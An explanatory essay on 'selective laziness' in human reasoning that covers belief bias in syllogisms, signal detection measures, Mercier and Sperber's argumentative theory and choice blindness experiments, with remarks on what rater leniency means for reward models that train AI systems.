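# Selective laziness: how people judge their own arguments and other people's, and what it means for raters of AI answers

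## What selective laziness means and the terms it rests on

Selective laziness is people's tendency to examine a reason superficially when they came up with it themselves or already agree with its conclusion, and more carefully when it comes from someone they disagree with. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) named this pattern in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. Their participants wrote arguments and, minutes later, were shown one of them as if a stranger had written it. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument.

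The finding is relevant to AI because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly on people's judgments of the models' answers, which contain many reasons.

### Arguments, valid and invalid

Philosophers use "argument" to mean a set of statements in which some, the premises, serve as reasons for another, the conclusion. In everyday English the word often means a quarrel.

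The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in NHPR's *The Selective Laziness Of Human Reasoning*, describes the sort of problem that the participants faced. A fruit and vegetable shop carries apples along with other products, and none of the apples are organic. What follows for sure? The options included that all the fruits are organic, that none of them are, and that some of them are not. The right answer is that some are not, and the full argument for it runs like this:

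- The shop has apples, and none of them are organic.
- All apples are fruits.
- Therefore some of the fruits in the shop are not organic.

The middle line does not appear in the problem because everyone knows it. An argument with two premises that share a term (here "apples") and a conclusion that joins the other two terms is a syllogism. When the speaker leaves a premise unsaid, logicians call the argument an enthymeme. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument* has a more contentious example: "You should believe that abortion is immoral. You're a Catholic." This argument depends mostly on the unsaid premise that all Catholics should believe abortion is immoral.

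The apple argument is valid, which means that its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. A counterexample would be a shop that sells apples that are not organic but no fruit that is not organic. Such a shop is impossible because apples are fruit.

Now suppose a shopper picks "none of the fruits are organic" and gives the reason "apples are fruits, and none of the apples are organic." Both premises are true and relevant. But the argument is invalid, because if the shop sold organic pears, the premises would still be true and the conclusion would be false. The conclusion could be true anyway, since the shop may sell no organic fruit. Validity concerns only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. So, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* points out, finding a flaw in one argument for a conclusion is not enough to reject the conclusion.

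People find it hard to keep these two questions apart. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) gives a standard example: all flowers have petals, all roses have petals, therefore all roses are flowers. Many people call this argument valid, but it isn't. The flaw is easy to see in an argument of nearly the same form with an absurd conclusion: all basketballs are round, the Earth is round, therefore the Earth is a basketball. Psychologists use the term "belief bias" for judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises.

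Experimenters like syllogisms because each one has a right answer that doesn't depend on opinion. Most everyday arguments are looser. If 97% of the Republicans in a town voted for a candidate and Jones is a Republican there, Jones very probably voted for that candidate, but the premises don't guarantee it. Arguments like this vary in strength, and two careful judges may disagree about how strong one is. Much of what an AI system writes to support an answer is of this kind, so it is harder to measure how well a rater judges than how well a participant handles syllogisms.

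### Producing reasons and evaluating them

Production is finding reasons for a view, and evaluation is judging whether given reasons support a view. Hugo Mercier illustrates both with a voter in his 2016 review, *The Argumentative Theory*. The voter produces reasons when looking for grounds to accept "you should vote for Arturo", and evaluates a reason when asking whether "Arturo has good economic policies" is a good reason to vote for him. In a conversation, people switch between the two at every turn.

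*Précis of The Enigma of Reason* (Mercier and Sperber, 2019) describes two ways that producing or evaluating reasons can go wrong, bias and poor quality control. Bias concerns which side the reasons favour, and quality control concerns how good a reason has to be before the person is satisfied with it. On their account, people who produce reasons are biased, because they mostly find reasons for their own side, and lazy, because they ask little of those reasons. People who evaluate other people's reasons are neither biased nor lazy. The "laziness" in selective laziness refers only to the failure of quality control, so a lawyer who gives excellent reasons, but only for the client's side, is biased but not lazy.

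A lack of judgment can be a fault in producing arguments as well as in evaluating them, because a person who writes a reason down has also accepted it. The shopper in the example could have thought of the organic pears but did not look for them. Trouche and colleagues infer laziness in the same way. People who give a wrong answer to a logical problem are satisfied with the argument they found for it, and that argument must be flawed because no sound argument leads to a wrong answer.

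Mercier and Sperber say that people are demanding when they evaluate other people's reasons, "at least when the reasons aim at changing our mind". That condition does not cover someone who evaluates a stranger's argument for a view they already hold.

### Whose argument it is, and whether one agrees with it

People almost always agree with the conclusions of the arguments they produce, so a study that compares "my argument" with "my opponent's argument" changes both authorship and agreement. The table separates the two. Each cell shows the level of scrutiny we would expect if scrutiny depends on agreement rather than authorship, which is how Trouche and colleagues state the general pattern.

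| | The person agrees with the conclusion | The person disagrees with the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own argument | Ordinary production, such as the shopper's answer. Light scrutiny. | Rare: the person has had a change of mind, or does not recognize the argument. Careful scrutiny. |
| Someone else's argument | An ally's argument. Light scrutiny. | An opponent's argument. Careful scrutiny. |

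How people judge an ally's argument can help show whether authorship or agreement makes them lazy. If authorship does, they should examine the argument carefully, since they did not write it, but if agreement does, they should accept it with little scrutiny. The limited evidence from before 2015 favours agreement. Mercier reports that when people who already agree exchange arguments, the arguments accumulate without much examination, and the group sometimes becomes more extreme. Experiments on belief bias also favour agreement, since participants are lenient towards other people's arguments when they like the conclusion. This evidence does not rule out an additional effect of authorship. The 2015 experiments cannot separate the two explanations on their own, because presenting a participant's argument as a stranger's also made it an argument against the answer the participant seemed to have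 given.

The table doesn't cover people who have no opinion about the conclusion. Having no opinion is common when someone reads about an unfamiliar subject, and neither version of the claim gives a clear prediction for that case.

### Strictness and discrimination

Examining arguments "more carefully" can mean rejecting more of them or being better at telling bad ones from good. Strictness is how many arguments a person rejects, good and bad together. Discrimination is how much more often the person rejects bad arguments than good ones.

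Suppose two judges, Ann and Ben, each read 100 good and 100 bad arguments. Ann rejects 60 of the good ones and 60 of the bad ones. She is strict, with 120 rejections, but she does not discriminate, because she tells good arguments from bad no better than chance. Ben rejects 20 of the good ones and 70 of the bad ones. He is less strict, with 90 rejections, but he does discriminate. So if we know only that people rejected more than half of their own arguments, we know how strict they were. To learn whether they discriminated, we have to compare how often they rejected valid arguments with how often they rejected invalid ones.

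Psychologists often measure the two with signal detection theory, a method that they also use in research on perception and memory. Let H be the share of good arguments that a judge accepts and F the share of bad arguments that the judge accepts. The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

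where d′ measures discrimination and c measures strictness, with higher values of c for stricter judges. Ann has H = 0.4 and F = 0.4, which gives d′ = 0 and c of about 0.25. Ben has H = 0.8 and F = 0.3, which gives d′ of about 1.37 and c of about −0.16.

The distinction matters for the evidence behind selective laziness. In a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, the classic study of belief bias, participants accepted 92% of valid arguments and 92% of invalid ones when the conclusion was believable. When it was unbelievable, they accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones. At face value, people are both more lenient and worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when they find the conclusion believable, and Trouche and colleagues read the result that way.

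The second half of that reading, the loss of discrimination, is in dispute. Trippas and colleagues (2018) pooled 22 studies with 993 participants and found that believability does not in general change people's ability to tell valid syllogisms from invalid ones, though it did seem to for some people, depending on how well they reason. A smaller experiment by Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, did find an effect. Its 76 students scored 0.76 on a measure closely related to d′ for unbelievable conclusions and 0.57 for believable ones, a modest gap compared with the one in the 1983 figures. The leniency looks solid, and the loss of discrimination looks small or confined to some people. These studies also differ from real disputes, because hardly anyone has a stake in conclusions such as whether roses are flowers.

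A person can judge an argument fairly and still not be moved by it, but experimenters often see only whether the person adopted the conclusion. Mercier imagines a couple, Sarah and Martin, choosing between two apartments. Martin says his commute would be shorter from the one in Brooklyn. Sarah may agree that this counts in its favour but still prefer the one in Soho because her other reasons outweigh it. An observer who recorded only her choice would conclude that she had rejected a good argument.

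### Raters and reward models

A rater is a person, or sometimes another model, whose judgments of AI answers developers use to train or test a model. Often the rater sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score. They usually fit the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B equals 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The choices don't include the raters' reasons for making them. If raters keep preferring answers that support an agreeable conclusion with a bad reason, the reward model will score such answers highly and the language model will learn to write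 more of them. If raters notice the bad reasons and reject those answers, the language model will learn to write fewer of them.

When a rater has to choose between two answers, being equally strict with both doesn't affect the choice, but discrimination does. Leniency towards agreeable conclusions also matters, because it can favour one answer over the other. In the 1983 experiment, participants accepted 92% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions but only 46% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. They weren't choosing between two arguments, so the figures give only a rough idea of the danger. But the results suggest that raters could reward bad reasons even if believing a conclusion doesn't affect their discrimination.

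How much of this happens depends on the rater's relation to the answer. Like a critic, the rater did not write it. But the rater may already agree with its conclusion or have no view on it, and may not feel that anyone is trying to change their mind. It is therefore unclear whether a rater reading a model's argument is in a position more like that of a critic or of the argument's author.

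## Weak reasons for one's own side, and a theory that explains them, 1975 to 2014

Before 2015, psychologists had much evidence that people settle for weak reasons for their own views, and some evidence that they judge other people's reasons fairly well. This evidence came from separate lines of research with different tasks and arguments, which limited what anyone could conclude.

### Reasons that come after the answer

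Much of the pessimism about human reasoning goes back to the selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Participants see four cards showing, for example, A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other." The right answer is A and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number behind it would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4, although the rule allows any letter behind the 4. Only about 10% of people working alone get it right.

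In 1975 Wason and Jonathan Evans studied how people explain their choices. They compared the ordinary rule with a negative one: if there is a vowel on one side, there is not an even number on the other. For the negative rule, A and 4 are the right cards. Participants tended to pick the cards that the rule mentions in either case, so they were usually wrong with the ordinary rule and right with the negative one. Their explanations fitted whatever they had picked. With the negative rule they talked about looking for a card that would break it, and with the ordinary rule they talked about confirming it. Wason and Evans concluded that one kind of thinking chose the cards and another supplied the explanation. A year later they gave participants an answer, told them it was correct and asked why. Different groups got different answers, some of them wrong, and participants confidently found reasons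 for them.

It is unclear how much this shows, since people who have to justify an answer will naturally look for a justification, and the puzzle is artificial. But two studies of everyday questions found something similar without asking anyone to defend an answer they had not chosen.

In 1985 David Perkins reported a study that asked people questions such as whether restoring the military draft would significantly increase America's ability to influence world events. Participants thought for a few minutes, then stated and defended their view to an experimenter. They included students from the first year of high school through graduate school, and people who had left school years before. Perkins did not use the word "argument", so that nobody would become defensive, and he rated the answers for complexity, evenhandedness and general soundness. Education made very little difference to the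 ratings. In his view, people stop thinking once an argument makes "superficial sense". For example, someone might answer that a draft would make the army bigger and that a bigger army has more influence. A person satisfied with that answer won't ask whether the size of the army is what limits American influence.

In her 1991 study, Deanna Kuhn asked 160 people, aged 14 to 69 and balanced by sex and education, what causes prisoners to return to crime, children to fail in school, and unemployment. Only 16% consistently gave genuine evidence for their explanations. About 30% gave what Kuhn called pseudoevidence, an example or story that illustrates the explanation but does not test it. A person who blames school failure on trouble at home might describe a boy who can't concentrate because his parents fight. The story shows how trouble at home could cause failure, but finding out whether it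 does would require comparing children with and without such trouble. Many participants had never considered that there might be another explanation.

Some of this was probably unfair to the participants. Hardly anyone knows figures on reoffending offhand, and Mercier and Sperber point out in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that later experiments found people prefer genuine evidence when it is available. That accounts for the missing evidence, but it doesn't explain why people were so satisfied with what they had.

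### Judging an argument by its conclusion

In the studies so far, people produced reasons. The classic work on how they judge reasons written by someone else is *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983). In its first experiment, 24 students read four short passages written like newspaper articles. One passage, about police dogs, included the statements that no highly trained dogs are vicious and that some police dogs are vicious. The students had to judge whether it follows that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs.

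The conclusion sounds true, but it doesn't follow, because every highly trained dog might be a police dog. The premises instead imply that some police dogs are not highly trained, which people find harder to believe. Separate groups of students rated the believable sentence at 6.4 on a seven-point scale and the unbelievable one at 2.8. By reversing the order of the terms, Evans and colleagues could change how believable a conclusion was without changing the form of the argument. They also used only premises with "no" and "some", which mean the same when read backwards. This ruled out the rival explanation that people go wrong by reading "all A are B" as "all B are A".

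The second experiment had 64 participants and the third had 32. The table gives the percentage of arguments that participants accepted in each case, along with d′ (discrimination) and c (strictness), which are calculated from those percentages using the formulas given earlier.

| Experiment | Conclusion | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Believable | 92% | 92% | 0.00 | −1.41 |
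| 1 | Unbelievable | 46% | 8% | 1.30 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Believable | 86% | 66% | 0.67 | −0.75 |
| 2 | Unbelievable | 62% | 13% | 1.43 | 0.41 |
| 3 | Believable | 91% | 67% | 0.90 | −0.89 |
| 3 | Unbelievable | 53% | 6% | 1.63 | 0.74 |

In every experiment, participants were much stricter with unbelievable conclusions, and they also seem to have been better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable. The first experiment, whose figures were given earlier, had the most extreme results. In the larger second experiment, validity also affected judgments of arguments with believable conclusions, but less than it affected judgments of those with unbelievable ones. Each student judged only one argument of each kind (two in the third experiment), so the group results can't show how well any individual told valid arguments from invalid ones.

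The bias was hard to remove. In the second experiment, some participants read the premises without the article, some thought aloud, and some did not have to explain themselves, but these changes made little difference. In the third, participants were told twice to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically. They were still right only 43% of the time when logic and belief conflicted.

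Evans and colleagues also recorded what participants said. When an argument was valid but its conclusion was unbelievable, 68% of the participants who accepted it mentioned both premises, compared with 19% of those who rejected it. Of those who rejected it, 63% brought up irrelevant information, such as things they knew about the subject. Evans and colleagues thought some of these remarks were reasons people found after they had decided, as in the selection task, and others were honest reports of how they had reasoned.

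Logic matters less when a conclusion is believable. One explanation is that people accept conclusions they agree with uncritically and check the logic only when they disagree. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call this the selective scrutiny account in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. It is very close to what psychologists now call selective laziness, but it considers only whether people agree with the conclusion, not whose argument it is. Evans and colleagues compared selective scrutiny with a 1979 finding by Lord, Lepper and Ross that people take a study at face value when they like its result and criticize its methods when they don't.

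But their own recordings gave this explanation little support. If disbelief makes people check, they should turn to the premises more often when the conclusion is unbelievable. Among participants who thought aloud, 43% mentioned only the conclusion when it was believable, and 38% when it was unbelievable. The share who started with the conclusion and then went back to the premises was 27% for believable conclusions and 31% for unbelievable ones. Both differences are in the predicted direction, but much too small to explain the gap in acceptance. People who did start from the premises still accepted 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

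Evans and colleagues therefore preferred other explanations. An invalid conclusion may still be compatible with the premises, even though they don't guarantee it, so participants may have felt free to go with what they believed. Or the beliefs may have differed in strength, since the "believable" sentences scored near the top of the scale and the "unbelievable" ones only about a point below its middle. I don't think this evidence rules out selective scrutiny, because whether people mention a premise doesn't reliably show whether they tested it.

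### Does belief change strictness or discrimination?

Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit objected in 2010 that the whole pattern might come from how strictly people judge arguments. Since 1983, researchers had measured discrimination by subtracting the percentage of invalid arguments that people accept from the percentage of valid ones they accept. This works only if becoming more lenient raises both percentages by the same number of points. That can't happen when one percentage is already near 100, because it has almost no room to rise.

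A judge with a d′ of 1 and no bias toward accepting or rejecting accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. If the judge lowers the bar for accepting an argument by one standard deviation, the rates rise to 93% and 69%, and the gap shrinks to 24 points. Someone who measured ability by this gap would conclude that the judge had become worse at logic, even though the judge can still tell valid arguments from invalid ones equally well.

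To get around this, Dube and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in each answer. These ratings trace a curve showing how many valid and invalid arguments a person would accept at several levels of strictness. Believable and unbelievable arguments lay at different points on the same curve, whereas they would have lain on different curves if belief affected discrimination. *The neural correlates of belief bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) gives figures from one of these experiments. Participants accepted 86% of valid and 61% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, and 68% and 32% when it wasn't. The gaps of 25 and 36 points look like a real difference in reasoning, but the d′ values are nearly the same, at about 0.80 and 0.94.

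After the same correction, the 1983 results still show a difference in d′ of 0.7 or more in every experiment. Those samples were small, though, and d′ can be misleading when it is calculated from the pooled answers of people who differ in strictness. So the evidence that only strictness changes comes mostly from the later data.

Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", acceptance of valid and invalid arguments does rise together in a straight line. In their reanalysis, a model with an effect on reasoning fitted the old data better, and fitted Dube's own data somewhat better. Dube and colleagues responded the same year. In 2013 Trippas, Handley and Verde reported a middle position. They found that belief always changed how strict people were, and that it also changed how well they told valid from invalid arguments among people of higher cognitive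 ability, with complex syllogisms and with unlimited time. The later meta-analysis by Trippas and colleagues fits this. Across all 22 studies, the estimated probability that people discriminate better when conclusions are unbelievable was only 0.68. In one experiment it was 0.93 for participants with no time limit and 0.04 for those who had ten seconds, so disbelief may improve people's reasoning only when they have enough time.

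People may set a lower bar for arguments with believable conclusions, but the same data could arise if they keep the same bar and a believable conclusion makes the argument itself seem stronger. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017) tried to separate these explanations in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*. In one experiment, 38 students judged arguments with both believable and unbelievable conclusions. In another, 40 students saw only believable conclusions and 39 saw only unbelievable ones. If believable arguments just seemed stronger, each group should have set its bar to suit the arguments it saw, and the difference between the groups should have disappeared. The difference was as large as in the first experiment, which favours the lower bar. However, the test assumes that people set a new bar for each experiment. If they bring one with them from everyday life, both explanations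 predict the same result.

For selective laziness the dispute means that people who "scrutinize" a conclusion they dislike may mostly be rejecting more arguments, including good ones.

### Why a speaker can be lazy and a listener can't

Most psychologists had assumed that reasoning exists to improve a person's own beliefs and decisions, so they treated these results as failures. Mercier and Sperber instead proposed the argumentative theory, which holds that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others and judge other people's attempts to persuade them.

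The argument starts from communication in general. Animals keep sending and receiving signals only if both sides benefit, so communication can break down when senders gain by deceiving. Human listeners protect themselves by keeping track of whom they can trust and by checking whether what they hear fits with what they already believe. But these checks also lead listeners to reject true, surprising information from speakers they have no special reason to trust, which leaves both worse off.

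Arguments let a listener accept a claim without having to trust the speaker. The speaker can start from premises the listener already accepts and show that rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it. The listener then only has to judge whether the conclusion follows.

This explains why speakers would mostly look for reasons on their own side, since reasons for the other side don't help them persuade anyone. It is less obvious why they would settle for weak ones. *Natural born arguers*, an article that presents the theory to education researchers, attributes this to the difficulty of anticipating objections, which the listener can identify much more easily. So the speaker may as well begin with a generic reason that takes little effort to find. If it convinces the listener, further work would have been wasted. If it doesn't, the listener will usually explain why, and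 the speaker can answer that particular objection.

Suppose a generic reason takes one minute to find and convinces the listener 40% of the time. When it fails, hearing the objection and answering it takes four more minutes, so the speaker spends 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4 minutes on average. Preparing a case that deals with every likely objection in advance might take ten. In general, starting with a generic reason saves time on average when k + (1 − p)r is less than K, where k is the time needed to find the reason, p the chance that it convinces the listener, r the time needed to hear and answer the objection, and K the time needed to prepare the thorough case.

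The calculation depends on someone objecting and on the speaker having a second chance to speak. A person who reasons alone stops after the first minute, so a bad reason goes uncorrected. Lawyers, politicians and scientists who prepare a speech don't get a second chance, so they have to anticipate objections, which they find hard even with strong incentives.

Listeners, by contrast, can't leave the checking to anyone else. Other people can mislead them if they accept weak arguments, and they lose useful information if they reject strong ones. So the theory predicts that they will be demanding but fair. Under the theory, they have less reason to be demanding when they already hold the conclusion, because it passes the check against their beliefs without any argument.

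Mercier and Sperber use this to reinterpret Perkins and Kuhn. The experimenters in those studies did not challenge what participants told them, so participants had no reason to go beyond their first attempt. In a 1997 study by Kuhn and colleagues, people's arguments improved after they debated the topic. Participants in the earlier studies had also rarely anticipated counterarguments, which Perkins and Kuhn considered a serious failing. But people find counterarguments easily when the claim is someone else's. In a 1994 study by Kuhn and colleagues, nearly all the mock jurors could argue against a verdict that was not their own.

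One objection is that the theory could be a "just so story", an evolutionary tale made up to fit the facts. Mercier and Sperber reply that one can infer what a thing is for from what it does well and badly, and that their hypothesis would fail if reasoning turned out to work best for some other purpose. *Natural born arguers* compares this to working out that a saw is for cutting without knowing who made it. The reply is fair, but it supports the claim about how reasoning works today better than the claim about how it evolved. Someone could accept the asymmetry between speakers and listeners without taking a position on how it evolved.

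The other objection is that listeners don't seem very fair. Edwards and Smith (1996) showed people the argument that the death penalty should stay because executing a murderer ensures that he will never kill again. Opponents of the death penalty rated it as weaker than supporters did. According to *Natural born arguers*, opponents do see the force of the argument at first, but then they think of counterarguments and give a rating that reflects both. On this view, the bias comes from producing counterarguments, not from evaluating the original. As support, the article says that people seem to judge conclusive arguments, such as a proof of the right answer to a maths puzzle, without bias because there is nothing to say against them. But experimenters usually record only the final rating, so for most real topics it is hard to check whether the first impression was fair.

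### Or perhaps people are just lazy

Daniel Kahneman's 2011 account of the same failures is simpler. It is a dual-process theory, one that distinguishes fast, automatic intuition (System 1) from slow, effortful deliberation (System 2). People could correct their intuitions by deliberating, but they are lazy about it and often accept the first answer that comes to mind.

The standard example is the bat and ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people answer 10 cents, and only around 15% give the right answer, 5 cents. People who answer 10 cents usually reason that 10 cents and $1 make $1.10, but they don't take the few seconds needed to check the price difference, which would be only 90 cents.

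Both theories explain why people are satisfied with their own bad reasons, but they make different predictions about other people's. If people are simply lazy thinkers, they should judge a stranger's argument about as lazily as their own, whereas Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts that they will become careful as soon as the stranger tries to convince them of something they don't believe.

If people were only saving effort, paying them for right answers should help, but Mercier and Sperber cite several studies in which even substantial payments made little difference to reasoning. This is some evidence against simple laziness, though someone who feels sure of an answer has no reason to check it, even when paid to be right. A dual-process theorist could also say that disagreement triggers System 2, much as in the selective scrutiny account. So if people did turn out to be harder on strangers'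 arguments than on their own, that would refute only the simplest version of the lazy-deliberation view.

### Groups that argue

If people judge other people's arguments well, groups should do better than individuals on problems where someone can demonstrate the right answer. David Moshman and Molly Geil tested this in 1998 with the selection task. Mercier and Sperber report that groups solved it about 80% of the time, compared with the usual 10% or so for individuals.

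If each person has a 10% chance of solving the task alone, a group of five contains at least one solver with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. That is how often groups could succeed if they only passed on an answer that one member already had. To reach 80%, members must have corrected one another's partial answers or found the solution during the discussion.

Critics suggested that groups might do well on the selection task because members defer to whoever seems smartest, or just try harder. Transcripts of the discussions are evidence against deference, because most participants changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that they were wrong. General intelligence is also a poor guide to who has the right answer, since its correlation with success on the task is only 0.33. The effort explanation is doubtful too, because groups usually achieve less than one would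 expect from their members' abilities.

Confidence is a more serious alternative explanation, since a confident member might persuade the group whether right or wrong. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested this by showing individuals an argument against the answer they had just given, with no sign of how confident its author was. Many participants switched to the correct answer, and hardly any switched to an incorrect one. The most confident were as likely to change their minds as the least confident. In further experiments with adults and with ten-year-olds, a group member who had the right answer nearly always convinced the rest, even when someone else was more confident.

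This is the best evidence from before 2015 that people can tell good arguments against their own view from bad ones. In the terms used earlier, it is evidence of discrimination and not only of strictness. But the puzzles had demonstrable answers, and a good argument for such an answer is unusually hard to resist. The group discussions also don't show the effect of evaluation alone, because members objected, replied and tried again.

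### Why the separate studies could not prove it

Perkins and Kuhn found that people give poor reasons for their own views, while studies of persuasion found that people distinguish well between strong and weak reasons that others give them. In a 1979 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, students read arguments for a compulsory final exam. Some read strong ones, such as data showing that graduate schools prefer applicants who have passed one. Others read weak ones, such as a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should take the exam because graduate students have to. Students whom the exam would affect were much more impressed by the strong arguments than by the weak ones. Together, these findings suggest, but don't establish, that people are lax with their own reasons and careful with other people's.

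But Petty and Cacioppo wrote some of their arguments to be bad, and deliberately bad arguments may be easier to spot than the bad ones people come up with themselves. The studies also differed in their topics and in how much participants knew about them.

Even when the subject is the same, people who judge all arguments by one standard can seem to favour their own, only because their own are better. Suppose they accept 90% of good arguments and 40% of bad ones, whoever made them. If 80% of their own arguments are good, they will accept 80% of their own. If only 30% of the arguments they hear from strangers are good, they will accept 55% of those.

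A person's own arguments are also a selected sample. Nearly everything people write down has already passed their own check, so they accept close to 100% of it whatever their standard is. The experiments on belief bias avoid these problems because the researchers controlled the form of each argument. But the researchers also wrote all the arguments, so the experiments show how agreeing with a conclusion affects people's judgment and can't test the effect of having written the argument.

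Researchers had not yet run an experiment in which the same person judges the same argument twice, once as its author and once as a critic. Such an experiment would work only if people didn't recognize an argument they had written a few minutes earlier, along with the answer it supports, and research on choice blindness had found that they often don't.

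## Choice blindness: how experimenters changed people's answers unnoticed, 2005 to 2014

People show choice blindness when they don't notice that someone has replaced their recorded choice with another, and they often give reasons for the replacement. In the 1970s, Wason and Evans found that people confidently explain an answer that an experimenter gives them. From 2005, a group at Lund University in Sweden also made people believe that the answer was their own.

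### Swapping a face

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. The experimenter showed a participant photographs of two women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Behind each photograph was a hidden card showing the other face. When the participant pointed, the experimenter laid the pictures face down and slid the card from behind the chosen photograph across the table, covering the picture on top with a sleeve. About two seconds later the participant picked up the card, which showed the rejected face, and had to explain the choice.

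Each of the 120 participants judged 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter swapped the faces in the 7th, 10th and 14th pairs. Excluding two participants who saw how the trick worked left 354 swaps. Participants objected at once to 46 of these (13%), or to at most 26% if everything they reported afterwards is included. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose. Unlimited time helped, but even people who had it and saw clearly different faces caught no more than 27% of the swaps at once. Whether the two faces looked alike made no difference to detection.

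Independent raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, found no difference in detail, emotion or certainty between those explanations and the rest. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of those explanations. Some explanations must have been based on the swapped picture, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said it was for her dark hair. Others clearly came from the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said "because she smiled". Most, such as a remark about a nice face, would fit either picture.

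Psychologists call explanations like the dark-hair one confabulation. Bortolotti (2017) stresses in *Stranger than Fiction* that confabulating isn't lying, because people who do it believe the story they tell, although they lack the evidence for it.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, looked for signs that people make up reasons for their real choices too. They compared the wording of 228 explanations of real choices with that of 163 explanations of swapped choices. They found very few differences, and none that would remain statistically significant after a correction for the 30 or more comparisons they made. But similar wording can't settle the question, because "nice eyes" may be a true reason in one case and an invention in another.

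### Reversing an opinion

Most people have little at stake in a stranger's face, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated statements of general principle, and the other half rated statements on current issues, such as whether large-scale government monitoring of e-mail to fight crime and terrorism should be forbidden.

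The form was on a clipboard, with some of its statements printed on a slip lightly glued to the first page. Under the slip, the page had the same statements reversed, so that "forbidden" became "permitted". When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off the page. When they turned back to the first page, their own ratings were beside the opposite statements. The experimenter had them read out three answers, two of them reversed, and summed up each one ("so you do agree that...") before asking them to explain it.

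Participants caught 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, either at once or when asked later. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had first marked, as agreed by three raters who didn't know the original answers. People with stronger opinions on a statement caught more reversals, but nearly a third still went unnoticed when the original answer was at the very end of the scale.

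Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) ran the next study, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, in the last stretch of Sweden's 2010 election campaign. Voters marked their voting intention on a 100 mm line between the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, then rated 12 policies on which the two disagreed. Meanwhile, the experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet with answers that leaned toward the opposing coalition and stuck it over the original by sleight of hand. The experimenter did this to 113 voters and left the answers of another 47 unchanged.

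On average, the experimenter altered 6.8 of the 12 answers and asked participants to explain four of the altered ones. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, usually saying they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. The experimenter then added up the answers in front of them, and 92% accepted a total that put them on the wrong side.

### Whether later choices follow the false ones

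After seeing the total, the Swedish voters marked their voting intention again. Their marks had moved an average of 15.9 mm towards the side they had been led to think they favoured, compared with 1.7 mm among voters with unaltered answers. Hall and colleagues put the share of voters open to changing coalition at 48%, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Roughly 35% changed category: about 10% switched sides, 19% went from a side to undecided and 6% went from undecided to a side.

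The effect on votes did not appear in Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the experiment with 56 people in Buenos Aires shortly before a presidential election. Participants noticed only 40% of the altered answers they had to justify, but none of those who had named a candidate changed their vote. Several said they could not bring themselves to vote for the other party. In an online version with about 3,100 people, 5% of those who saw altered answers changed their intention, compared with 3.9% of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) later found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to the other candidate, at least momentarily.

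With faces, too, the change seems to be real but short-lived. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), 32 people in Singapore chose one face from each of 20 pairs on a computer, which swapped five of their choices. They then rated every face separately, and 25 of them did so again about two weeks later. The table shows how much more they liked the face they had originally chosen than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of their own ratings.

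| What happened after the choice | Same day | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| They explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| They explained the swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Even on the same day, people on average preferred the face they had really picked, but by less. Explaining a choice seems to have made people like the face they explained more. Hall and colleagues (2012) suggest something similar about moral opinions and connect it with Mercier and Sperber's theory, because their participants had unwittingly used their powers of persuasion on themselves. The face data can't confirm this, since participants also saw the face they explained one more time than the other, and that alone might have raised its rating.

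### Counting who noticed

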